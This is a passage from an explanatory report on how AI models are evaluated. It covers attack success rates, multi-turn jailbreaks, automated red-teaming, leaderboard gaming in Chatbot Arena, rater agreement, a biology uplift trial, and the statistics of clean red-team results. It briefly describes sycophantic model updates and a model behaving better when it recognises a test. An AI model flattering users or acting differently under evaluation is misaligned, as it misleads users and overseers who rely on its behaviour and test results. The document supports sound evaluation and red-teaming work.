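With p at 0.01 and k at 100, this is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> = 0.634, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 63% per target. If each attempt is ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker can get the same result with 1,000 attempts. Limiting the number of attempts can therefore help as much as improving the model. If the retailer locks an account after five blocked requests, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has a 4.9% chance of getting through on that account.

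The formula depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If one of 100 forbidden requests always works and the other 99 never do, the rate per attempt is 1%, and the rate per target is still 1% after 100 tries at each request. Whenever some targets are weaker than others, putting the average rate into the formula overstates how many will eventually fall. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. Evaluators should count the targets that actually fell and keep the record of each attempt so that others can recount. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, for example, the recorded refusal rates for one automated attack don't show whether the model refused on every attempt or only on some, so they can't be used to judge how consistently it refuses.

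Chouldechova and co-authors argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates from different campaigns are rarely comparable. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity, and they don't if one campaign counts a target as broken when any of 100 attempts succeeds while the other allows a single attempt. Both rates also have to be valid measurements of that quantity. Suppose two models each give a harmful reply to 100 of 1,000 attacks, but the second always attaches a warning. If the judge catches 90 of the first model's harmful replies and only 60 of the second's, the reported rates are 9% and 6%, and the second model looks a third safer than the first even though both gave the same number of harmful replies.

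Failure rates measured with different lists of attacks are also hard to compare. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use such lists and compared four of the best known. AdvBench has 500 adversarial strings, with harm defined as a breach of the model's safety constraints. BeaverTails has 30,207 question-and-answer pairs, with a definition of harm tied to successful jailbreaks (attacks that get past a model's trained refusals). A 5% failure rate on AdvBench therefore has no fixed relation to a 5% rate on BeaverTails.

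### One message or a whole conversation

The length of the exchange also matters because, as Anthropic points out, people usually extract harmful information by escalating gradually. A model that handles the first message well may go wrong by the fifth. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, and only the whole conversation shows that the user is looking for vulnerable people to target.

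Test messages written in advance can't be adapted to the model's replies. Anthropic instead has a second AI model play the user and respond to each reply. The tested model fails a conversation if any of its replies is inappropriate. This rule is sensible because an attacker needs only one harmful answer, but it makes the failure rate depend on the number of turns. A model with an independent 1% chance of replying inappropriately at each turn would fail about 18% of 20-turn conversations.

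Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 models. For eight of them, the two success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro looked strong against single messages but much weaker in conversation. Attacks on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite succeeded 34.05% of the time in a single turn but only 7.89% over multiple turns, the lowest multi-turn rate of any model. This is odd because an attacker with several turns could start with the single message that works. The two tests probably differ in more than length, perhaps in the content requested or the scoring method. In the fuller report, Cisco (2026) also warns that a model's overall multi-turn rate can hide large differences between attack strategies, so a low average doesn't rule out one strategy that works well.

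### What one working attack proves

The red teamer's refund showed the managers that the fraud was possible, but not how common it would be. An attack success rate doesn't measure that either, because it is calculated from attacks that testers chose, which differ from what ordinary users send.

Suppose her delivery note works 40% of the time. If five customers try the trick in a month, the retailer can expect to pay two fraudulent refunds. If somebody posts instructions online and 500 customers try it, the expected number rises to 200, even though the assistant hasn't changed. To estimate the loss, the managers need to know how many people will try, how often they will repeat the attempt and how soon staff will notice, none of which the campaign measures. Majumdar and colleagues add that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers, so a technique that took a specialist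 a week to develop may be rare in practice.

The frequency of an attack matters less when a single success would be disastrous. A $100 refund twice a month is tolerable, but a developer that finds one reliable way to extract instructions for a weapon from a model has good reason to delay its release, even if few people would look for that method.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. Similarly, the best attack found so far in adversarial testing shows the least that an attacker can do, and a campaign that finds no successful attacks does not show that none exist.

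### Fixed lists, automated attackers and specialists

Running a fixed list of attacks is the cheapest way to test. Like any benchmark, the list is good at catching regressions, but it can leak into training data and it contains no new attacks. Defences that do well on it may only be blocking familiar wordings. In 2025, researchers found that defences with good results against fixed sets of attacks failed when attackers adapted to the defences.

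An automated attacker also adapts. Typically, one model proposes an attack, the target replies, a judge scores the reply and the attacking model revises its next attempt. Such exchanges cost very little. The 1,200 conversations between AI buyers and sellers in *I Do Intend to Deliver* cost $18.12 in total.

Anthropic announced an automated red-teaming system called Anvil on the same day as its evaluation paper. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports the company's figures in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). In a bounty programme for a biology filter, human testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity attack for one of eight test questions and weaker attacks for three others. In a separate comparison, Anvil found a more severe attack than human testers had in 23 of 24 combinations and an equally severe one in the other. In a test for leaks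 of a model's private reasoning, Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, compared with about 102,200 for human experts.

Anthropic obtained these results with its own tool, and the number of requests excludes the computing Anvil used to generate each one. Even so, the gap is wide enough that paying specialists to try thousands of variations by hand would be hard to justify. Human red teamers are slow and expensive, and Majumdar and colleagues report that prolonged work with harmful material can damage their psychological health.

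Specialists are still useful for judging what an attack has produced. A biologist can tell whether a protocol would work, and a fraud investigator knows which details a criminal would need. Specialists can also suggest new kinds of attack. If a customer-care worker tells the red teamer that people often share an account with a former partner, she can try posing as an account holder who wants the other person's address. An automated attacker can then generate a thousand versions of that attack.

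### Harms that nobody put on the list

In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (September 2026), Madhava Gaikwad accepts that automated attackers beat people on standard benchmarks such as HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, but argues that this doesn't mean they can replace people. Every benchmark has a threat model, a list of harms fixed in advance. An automated attacker searches for ways to produce those harms and gets no credit for noticing that one is missing. He thinks the missing harms, which make up the threat-model coverage gap, tend to concern people unlike the benchmark's authors.

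He draws a parallel with cryptography. For about two decades, academics judged systems by the strength of their mathematics. Ross Anderson's 1993 survey of cash machine fraud found that the mathematics was sound and that almost all of the fraud came from faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and exploited human procedures.

In a small test, Gaikwad also put HarmBench requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. An automated judge labelled the replies. He dropped the requests for copyrighted text because the model could not write fluent song lyrics in Yoruba, and its failure to reproduce them looked like good behaviour. On the other 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe replies in English and 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) across the other five languages.

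If the true failure rate were the same in every language, all 35 failures would occur outside English only about once in 770 tries. That calculation treats the 375 attempts as independent, but they are the same 75 requests in five translations, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks. No Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba replies, and a small automated judge may make more mistakes in languages it handles poorly. Gaikwad fairly calls the test an existence proof. It shows that an English list can miss failures in other languages, but it doesn't show that a person is needed to find them, because he used a translation program.

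His stronger examples are harms that depend on local knowledge, such as slang or a religious or political reference that loses its force in translation. He says he would be proved wrong if an automated attacker, working only from an English-centred list, found such harms as often as evaluators who know the place. Nobody seems to have run that comparison, but it would be worth running with current models, because an attacking model that can be asked to suggest missing categories is less confined to the list than one that only rewrites prompts.

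Developers can learn about missing harms after release and add them to the next round of tests, but only if someone reports the incidents. Gaikwad agrees that these additions help, and cites a 79% success rate for multilingual attacks on GPT-4 in 2023 as a sign of how much has improved. However, public incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so a developer that relies on them will hear less about harms to people who rarely appear in that news.

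Alvarado Garcia and colleagues observe that red teamers usually picture the threat as a malicious person or an unexpected query, and so pay less attention to harms that involve no attacker. They cite research in which language models assigned lower-prestige jobs to speakers of African-American English than to speakers of Standard American English, which a model can do without being tricked. The oven case had no attacker either, since the woman only wanted to return a broken appliance.

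Gaikwad proposes separate scores for how efficiently testers search a stated threat model and how quickly they add harms that nobody had listed. He also wants benchmark publishers to state which languages, jurisdictions and settings they left out. The retailer could start by asking its telephone staff which customers never write in, and inviting some of those customers to try the assistant.

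## How people judge a model and where they err

If the retailer invites some of its telephone customers to try the assistant, it has to decide what to ask them to do. They could chat for as long as they like and say what bothered them, read pairs of replies and choose the better one, or try to return a toaster while somebody records whether they succeed. People make different mistakes in each exercise, and the results support different conclusions.

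### Experts using the model freely

In the least structured form of human judgement, people who know a subject use the model for whatever they think worth trying. They see what a user would see, can ask follow-up questions, and report their impressions in their own words. A returns manager who spends an afternoon with the assistant might write that it is too quick to say yes, even if nobody asked her about that and no form covered it.

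As in red teaming, experts notice errors that a lay reader would miss. In an undated report from the data-labelling company Scale AI, *A Holistic Approach for Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Slack, Wang and colleagues give the example of instructions for making a dangerous chemical that leave out a critical detail. A developer needs different experts for different risks. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's recommendations mention psychologists, biologists and political scientists.

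The returns manager can't say how often the assistant is too quick to say yes, or whether last month's version was worse. A colleague would have asked it different questions and might have formed a different impression. Surveying a developer's staff on whether a model has passed some ability threshold has a similar weakness, because each person answers from different experience. Impressions are also easy to overrule when every other test has produced a number. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that a GPT-4o update felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it in April 2025, and it turned out to flatter its users. The retailer could ask its returns manager for the three conversations that gave her the impression, and write test messages based on them.

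### Reading transcripts

A person reading transcripts sees the whole conversation afterwards without taking part in it. She can see any tools the assistant used and look up the returns policy while she reads. If the transcripts are a random sample, she can also count faults and estimate how common they are.

If the staff read only transcripts that led to complaints, they will miss the customers who were given a wrong deadline but left satisfied, while a random sample will mostly be about late parcels. It makes sense to read some of each and count them separately, since complaints alone can't show how common a problem is.

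The care worker who found the oven case could see that the assistant had ignored an injury, but not whether the boy got treatment, because a transcript ends when the customer stops typing. Reading 1,000 transcripts at three minutes each also takes 50 hours, and she is unlikely to be as attentive on the last day as on the first. The retailer can test for this by adding 20 of Monday's transcripts to Friday's pile without telling her and counting how many she marks differently.

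### Marking against a rubric

To compare versions, the retailer needs its raters to look for the same things. A rubric is a written scoring guide that lists what counts as a fault and how to mark it. Raters see one output at a time and record a mark, such as "violation" or "pass". With enough outputs, the marks give a rate that the staff can follow from one version to the next, provided that different raters would have given roughly the same marks. (NIST's pilot relied on annotators for work of this kind.)

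Suppose two raters each mark the same 100 outputs:

| | Second rater: violation | Second rater: pass |
|---|---|---|
| **First rater: violation** | 10 | 10 |
| **First rater: pass** | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 80 of the 100, which sounds respectable, but most outputs are fine, so much of that agreement may be luck. Cohen's kappa, which the *TACT-Bench* evaluators used to check their automated judge, corrects for it:

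$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the raters' observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Each rater flagged 20 outputs and passed 80. If they had done so at random, both would have flagged the same output 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and passed the same output 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so p<sub>e</sub> is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The problem is easier to see in the table, where both raters flagged only 10 of the 30 outputs that at least one of them flagged.

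Kappa depends on how common the fault is. If the raters had agreed on 40 violations and 40 passes, with the same 20 disagreements, agreement would still be 80% but kappa would be 0.6. So a kappa from a set with few violations is hard to compare with one from a set with many. A high kappa also doesn't mean the marks are right. Two raters asked whether each reply contains the word "sorry" would agree almost perfectly, but the retailer would learn very little about its assistant.

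Unclear instructions are one cause of low agreement. If the rubric's only question is whether a reply is "safe", one rater will flag the oven reply because it ignores the injury, and another will pass it because the assistant revealed nothing and broke no rule. The retailer can fix this by asking raters whether the reply urges an injured customer to get medical help.

Other disagreements come from carelessness or differences of opinion. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before discussion, they agreed on which proposal was better 53% of the time. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, but in other cases one of them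 had misread the proposal.

Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only the preferences a researcher felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues measured each researcher's agreement with the two in the other pair, who had held a separate discussion, so researchers persuading each other can't fully explain the rise. It came from the discussion and the confidence filter together. The retailer could copy both by having its raters discuss a first batch and mark how sure they are.

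### Choosing between two replies

Many people find it easier to say which of two replies they prefer than whether a reply deserves six or seven out of ten. In a side-by-side test, they see two replies to the same message, without the models' names, and choose one or declare a tie. Their choices show which model they prefer, but not whether either is good enough, since both replies to the woman with the broken oven could have ignored the injury.

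An evaluator with dozens of models has to turn thousands of such choices into a ranking. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength p and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

If people prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, A is 1.5 times as strong as B. If they also prefer B to model C 60% of the time, A is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as strong as C, and should win 2.25 / 3.25 = 69% of votes against it, even if nobody has compared the two directly. In practice, the evaluator finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes.

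This saves a lot of voting, but it assumes that preferences are transitive, so that if A generally beats B and B beats C, A will beat C. That can fail if A is good at code, B at letters and C at recipes, and the voters in each pairing wanted different things. The votes also have to be a fair sample, and some chain of comparisons has to connect every model to every other.

Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023, ranks models by users' votes. Anyone can send it a message, read replies from two anonymous models and vote on which is better. The site converts the votes into scores on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, excluding ties, and a 17-point lead about 52%. Users can therefore find it hard to distinguish models that are many places apart in the ranking.

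### What raters reward besides quality

In 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in the Arena, where it came second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users of the public version soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled replies they had seen in the Arena. LMArena, which runs the site, released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version consistently gave longer and more engaging answers. In a statement that Birchtree's *meta got tricky with llm benchmarks* reproduces, LMArena described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to The Decoder, the public version did significantly worse when Meta submitted it.

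This comparison shows that a developer can produce a version of a model that voters like much better than the one it releases. It isn't a controlled experiment, because the two versions may have differed in more than length and style. Some of the voters' preference may be reasonable, since some people want a chatty companion, but the retailer's customers mostly want to know when to post a parcel.

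Agreement with the user is harder to catch, because the person being flattered is also the judge. Suppose a customer is sure that she has 30 days to return a sale item, but the policy allows 14. One reply confirms her belief, and another politely corrects it. Unless she checks the policy, she has good reason to vote for the first. An independent rater who has the policy would vote for the second, so the retailer shouldn't let its customers grade answers to factual questions.

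### Entering many versions and publishing one

Developers can also improve their rankings by choosing which scores the public sees. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million Arena votes and found that some companies had tested many versions privately and published only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes in the Arena, and they disclose this.

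Every rating depends partly on luck, and the highest of many tends to reflect good luck. In a test reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error were about 20 points and overlapped, so readers should not have treated the difference as real. That is correct, but a company that published only the higher score would still rank four places higher.

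The size of the gain is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, with about 50 points from testing 20 versions in the main text and about 100 from testing 10 in a summary box. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It puts the real effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives about 22 points. The margins of error for Aya-Vision-8B imply a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest of 27 independent ratings with that error would be about 22 points too high on average. A model with a 22-point lead would win about 53% of votes.

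LMArena adds that this luck disappears as new users vote on the released model. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. Fresh votes should correct for luck, but they won't help if the chosen version won because it suited the voters' tastes, since new voters probably share them. LMArena argues that any substantial gain must come from a better model, which is true only if "better" means "preferred by people who vote in the Arena".

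Some evidence suggests that a developer can train for those preferences. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's additional training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. However, as LMArena notes, ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an automated judge, so no people voted in that experiment.

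### Comparing live versions

An A/B test is a live trial in which some users get the new model and others the old one, and the developer compares their reactions. Each user sees only one version and usually doesn't know about the trial. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups too large to be luck must come from the change of model.

Suppose the retailer gives each version to 10,000 customers, and 3% of them vote thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The new version gets 67% approval and the old one 62%. With only 300 votes each, the standard error of that 5-point difference is about 4 points, so it could easily be luck. The retailer also records whether every customer telephoned within a week. With the old version 15.0% did, and with the new one 13.8%. This difference is only 1.2 points, but its standard error is 0.5, so the new version probably reduces calls.

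Customers may have stopped calling because the assistant solved their problems, or because it confidently and wrongly told them they had 30 days. The second group will call in the third week, after the trial has ended. An A/B test can show how a change affects whatever is counted, but managers tend to count what customers do soon and often, so the test can miss delayed or rare problems. If one message in 5,000 mentions an injury, 20,000 messages will contain about four, too few to noticeably affect an average.

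### An uplift trial in a laboratory

Evaluators can test whether a model helps people do a task by running an uplift trial, which randomly assigns some people to do the task with the model and others to do it without. The result depends on what people accomplish, regardless of what they think of the model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It tested whether AI models help beginners with the kind of work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and 77 were randomly assigned to also use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters off.

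The participants had five tasks, ranging from measuring small volumes of liquid to producing a common laboratory virus. The staff told them what to achieve but not how, and left them to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

The main result was the share of people who completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

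With only nine successes in all, a few people make a large difference, so this result doesn't prove that AI didn't help. If three more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.38. The interval covers effects ranging from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI raising it from 6.6% to about 17%. A developer worried about misuse would treat those two cases very differently.

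The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed for a companion study had predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect, given the internet group's actual success rate.

Hong and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to combine the results of all five tasks. The estimated uplift for a typical task of this kind was 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The main result's interval has the same upper limit by coincidence, but it measures something different.) Under the statistical model's assumptions, the probability that AI helped at least a little is 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after the main comparison had proved uninformative, so it deserves less weight than a planned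 one.

The AI group also did better on most of the more detailed measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group took about six days less. The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of these a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell growing was statistically significant by the usual standard (P = 0.025). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter limit of 0.005 for new claims of cause and effect, which this result doesn't meet.

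The same guidelines list problems specific to trials of AI, such as people in the control group secretly using it. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and on the network, and only four people in the internet group reported using any. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions. The guidelines also recommend using the same version of the model throughout the study. In this trial, the AI group got newer models partway through, including GPT-5 in August, so the trial measured the effect of a changing set of models.

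AI models of mid-2025 seem to have given beginners modest help and are unlikely to have made them several times more successful. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case. A determined person with better tools, more practice and a 2026 model might do better. Participants attended 37 four-hour sessions on average, more than 22,000 hours in total, so a developer can't repeat the trial for every release.

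### When a model knows the answer and the user still fails

Hong and colleagues chose AI models partly for their high scores on biology benchmarks, some of which measure knowledge of laboratory procedures and the ability to find out why an experiment failed. Frontier models had outperformed experts on such tests. But the benchmarks measure how well a model answers questions written by experts, and beginners in the laboratory have to write their own.

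Getting useful help from a model requires knowing what to ask. A biologist whose cells are dying will mention how dense they were and when she last changed the liquid they grow in. A beginner may just say that they look wrong. The models in the trial could interpret photographs, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded one. Beginners also struggle to spot wrong answers. In the transcripts, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong in the assembly task. The AI group submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, and got them right about equally often.

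Some of the work is hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model, presumably because a video shows how to hold a flask without contaminating it. Small errors also add up over a long procedure. Someone who has a 90% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, with no chance to go back, will complete all of them about 12% of the time, but would score 90% on a benchmark that tests the steps separately.

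Heavier use of the models didn't predict success in the cell-growing task, though that comparison isn't randomised and people who were struggling may have asked for more help. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. An evaluator who had interviewed only the internet group would have overestimated the benefit of having AI.

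### Automated judges in place of people

Human review is slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly use an automated judge to mark outputs or choose between them. It can apply a rubric to 10,000 conversations overnight without tiring. Whether its marks can replace a person's depends on the judgement required.

When an AI model compares two replies, its choice may depend on which one it reads first. To deal with this, Slack and colleagues asked GPT-4-era models for the same judgement many times, in both orders. They accepted the model's verdict if it nearly always chose the same reply, and sent the pair to a person if the votes were split. They report 86% accuracy in matching human preferences with up to 20% of the comparisons automated, so people still judged most of them. Current models would probably allow a larger share, but the procedure is still a sensible way to decide which cases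 need a person.

Judges do well when the behaviour is easy to recognise, as the *TACT-Bench* judge did with explicit refusals. Bloom is an automated tool that measures how often and how severely a model shows a chosen behaviour. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) report that its scores correlate strongly with their own hand labels. A strong correlation is enough to rank models, but a judge that is consistently too lenient could still achieve one.

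Baig and colleagues tested models on the much vaguer question of which of two AI safety research proposals is better. They kept only the 92 pairs where a researcher had felt strongly and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference on 77% of these pairs. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed on 60%. If chance agreement is 50%, kappa is roughly 0.54 for the researchers and 0.2 for the model.

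With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, and almost all the other models scored even closer to chance. The 77% is also uncertain. A more conventional measure gave 83%, but only 50 of the pairs had scores from another researcher who had read both proposals. And since Baig and colleagues had removed the pairs on which researchers were unsure, the models did poorly even on comparatively clear cases. Developers shouldn't yet let an automated judge choose their research projects, though they could reasonably use one to count refusals.

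Even an automated judge that agrees perfectly with the human raters will inherit the gaps in their rubric. When marking replies about returns, it would have passed the oven reply because the deadline was correct. The retailer could also ask the judge to mention anything else that seemed wrong, and it might well mention the injury. But it would probably mention many other things too, and somebody would have to decide which mattered.

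The care worker saw the problem without having a definition of it. Evaluation still needs people to notice faults that nobody has defined and recognise them as faults, but people do this unreliably. Another care worker might have skimmed past the injury at the end of a long shift, and a rater paid by the transcript has little reason to stop and write about something the rubric doesn't mention. The retailer can improve its chances of catching such faults by leaving an empty box on the form and paying raters for the time it takes to fill it in.

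## How much a clean result or a single failure proves

Suppose the retailer repairs the refund fault and then sends the assistant 520 hostile messages, each trying to get money or personal details out of it, and none of them works. A faulty model could also pass this test by luck, so the result doesn't prove that the assistant is safe. The managers can calculate how often a faulty model would pass.

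### Passing by luck

If the assistant fails on a share p of such messages, it handles any one of them safely with probability 1 − p. If the messages are independent, the chance that it handles all n of them safely is

$$(1-p)^n$$

When p is too high to accept, this is the chance of wrongly clearing the assistant. An assistant that fails once in 1,000 messages has a 0.999<sup>520</sup> = 59% chance of passing the 520-message test. The retailer would need about 3,000 messages to get that chance below 5%. If the assistant failed once in 100 messages, 299 messages would be enough.

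The managers can also use the formula to find the highest failure rate consistent with a clean result. They set the chance of a clean result to 5%, so that (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, and take logarithms, which gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials with no failures is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. For 520 messages the exact limit is 0.57%, or one in 174. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would have been less than 5% likely. The probability that the rate is below 0.57% need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the managers had reason to believe before the test.

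The figures for 520 prompts come from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026). Kaur chose 520 because AdvBench contains that many harmful requests. The paper is a July 2026 preprint by a single author at the research group of APIsec, a security firm. Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and easy to check with a calculator. The failure rates are less certain, because Kaur assumed them from sparse published estimates.

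Showing that a new model is safer than the old one takes many more prompts than showing that its failure rate is low. Kaur calculates that a developer would need 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. A developer with a clean result on 520 prompts can say that the new model's failure rate is probably below 1%, but may have no good evidence that it is safer than the old model.

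### Shifting the odds

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the model is unsafe, divided by the probability of the same result if the model is acceptable. The result should multiply the odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio.

Suppose the managers would accept an assistant that fails on 0.05% of hostile messages but not one that fails on 0.1%, and think theirs is equally likely to be either. The unsafe assistant would get through the 520-message test without a failure 59% of the time, and the acceptable one 77% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is therefore 0.59/0.77, or about 0.77, which lowers the probability that the assistant is unsafe from 50% to 44%. Exactly one failure would have a likelihood ratio of 1.54 and raise that probability from 50% to 61%.

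Kaur repeats this comparison for other failure rates, always treating half the unsafe rate as acceptable. The table converts Kaur's results from bits to likelihood ratios.

| Failure rate of the unsafe model | Likelihood ratio, no failures in 520 | Likelihood ratio, one failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 1.99 |

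A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. At a 1% rate, a clean result divides the odds by about 14 and one failure divides them by about 7, so the clean result is stronger evidence. Below a rate of about 0.13%, one failure is stronger evidence. At 0.001%, one failure almost doubles the odds, while a clean result has almost no effect.

Kaur's claim that a clean result can outweigh a failure is easy to misread, because in the top two rows one failure also makes the model look safer. A model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520, so a single failure fits the acceptable model better. A clean result outweighs a failure that makes the model look less safe only between about 0.13% and 0.27%, and the difference there is small.

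The table also depends on Kaur's choice to compare a failure rate with half that rate, so one failure can at most double the odds. For a catastrophic harm, a developer may need to distinguish a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts from one that fails once in a million. With 520 prompts, one failure would then multiply the odds by about 600, while a clean result would only multiply them by 0.59. How low the odds must be before release depends on how much harm a mistaken release would do.

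### Attack campaigns and positive controls

The same reasoning applies to a red-teaming campaign, but the evaluator needs to know how often a whole campaign finds harm in unsafe models and in acceptable ones, rather than a failure rate per prompt. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. The probability of finding nothing is then 10% for an unsafe model and 90% for an acceptable one, so one clean campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. At the 0.1% failure rate in the table, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to reduce the odds as much.

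If the campaign finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by only 0.67. Even five independent clean campaigns would be slightly weaker evidence than one clean campaign of the better kind. The managers would also learn little about whether their model was unsafe if this method found harm, since it nearly always does. An attack success rate for one model can't reveal this problem.

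To learn how often a campaign catches an unsafe model, evaluators need a positive control, which is a model with a known fault. The retailer could use its old assistant, which paid a refund because of a forged delivery note. It could give that version to red teamers who haven't heard about the fault and count how many find it. Three successes out of three would be weak evidence, because three testers who each had only a 37% chance of finding the fault would all succeed 5% of the time. To be 95% confident that the chance is at least 90%, the retailer would need 29 successes out of 29.

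Kaur reports that AI laboratories routinely build models suitable for use as controls but almost never publish how often their tests catch these models. A control can also make a test look more effective than it is if the control's fault is easier to find than the new model's, or if the new model behaves better when it recognises a test. Measuring how often a campaign reports harm in acceptable models is harder still, because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for that rate, which makes a clean result weaker evidence that a model is acceptable.

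Evaluators also have to count trials correctly. A red teamer who sends 100 messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial. If she has overlooked a kind of attack, all 100 messages will probably miss it. If none of the messages succeeds, treating them as independent trials would put the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at about 3%. Counting the whole campaign as one trial puts the limit on such a campaign's chance of success at 95%. A second trial needs another tester, or a fresh start with no shared notes.

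### Prompts that resemble one another

A fixed list can contain fewer independent trials than it appears to, because benchmark makers often write a few templates and vary the wording. The usual correction gives an effective sample size of

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

where m is the average number of prompts in a group of similar ones, and r is the correlation between results in the same group. If r is 0, all n prompts count. If r is 1, every prompt in a group gives the same result, and only the number of groups counts.

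For 520 prompts in groups of ten with r = 0.1, the effective size is 520/1.9, or about 274. This correction is rough, and Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each group its own failure rate. With the same figures, that model raises the chance of false clearance for a 0.1% failure rate from 59% to about 70%.

Failures can be much more concentrated than that. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a model's results on many versions of one mathematics problem. About 82% of the model's failures occurred with one particular value, such as when 2/7 of the balls in the problem were blue. A test without that value would have missed most of them.

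Sampling several responses to each prompt causes a similar problem. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts led Claude 2 to give a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response (between 0.33% and 3.09%), but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

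One safe answer to a prompt is also weak evidence that the next will be safe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B was asked once and always picked the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they allowed some randomness and sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

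### Prompts that resemble real use

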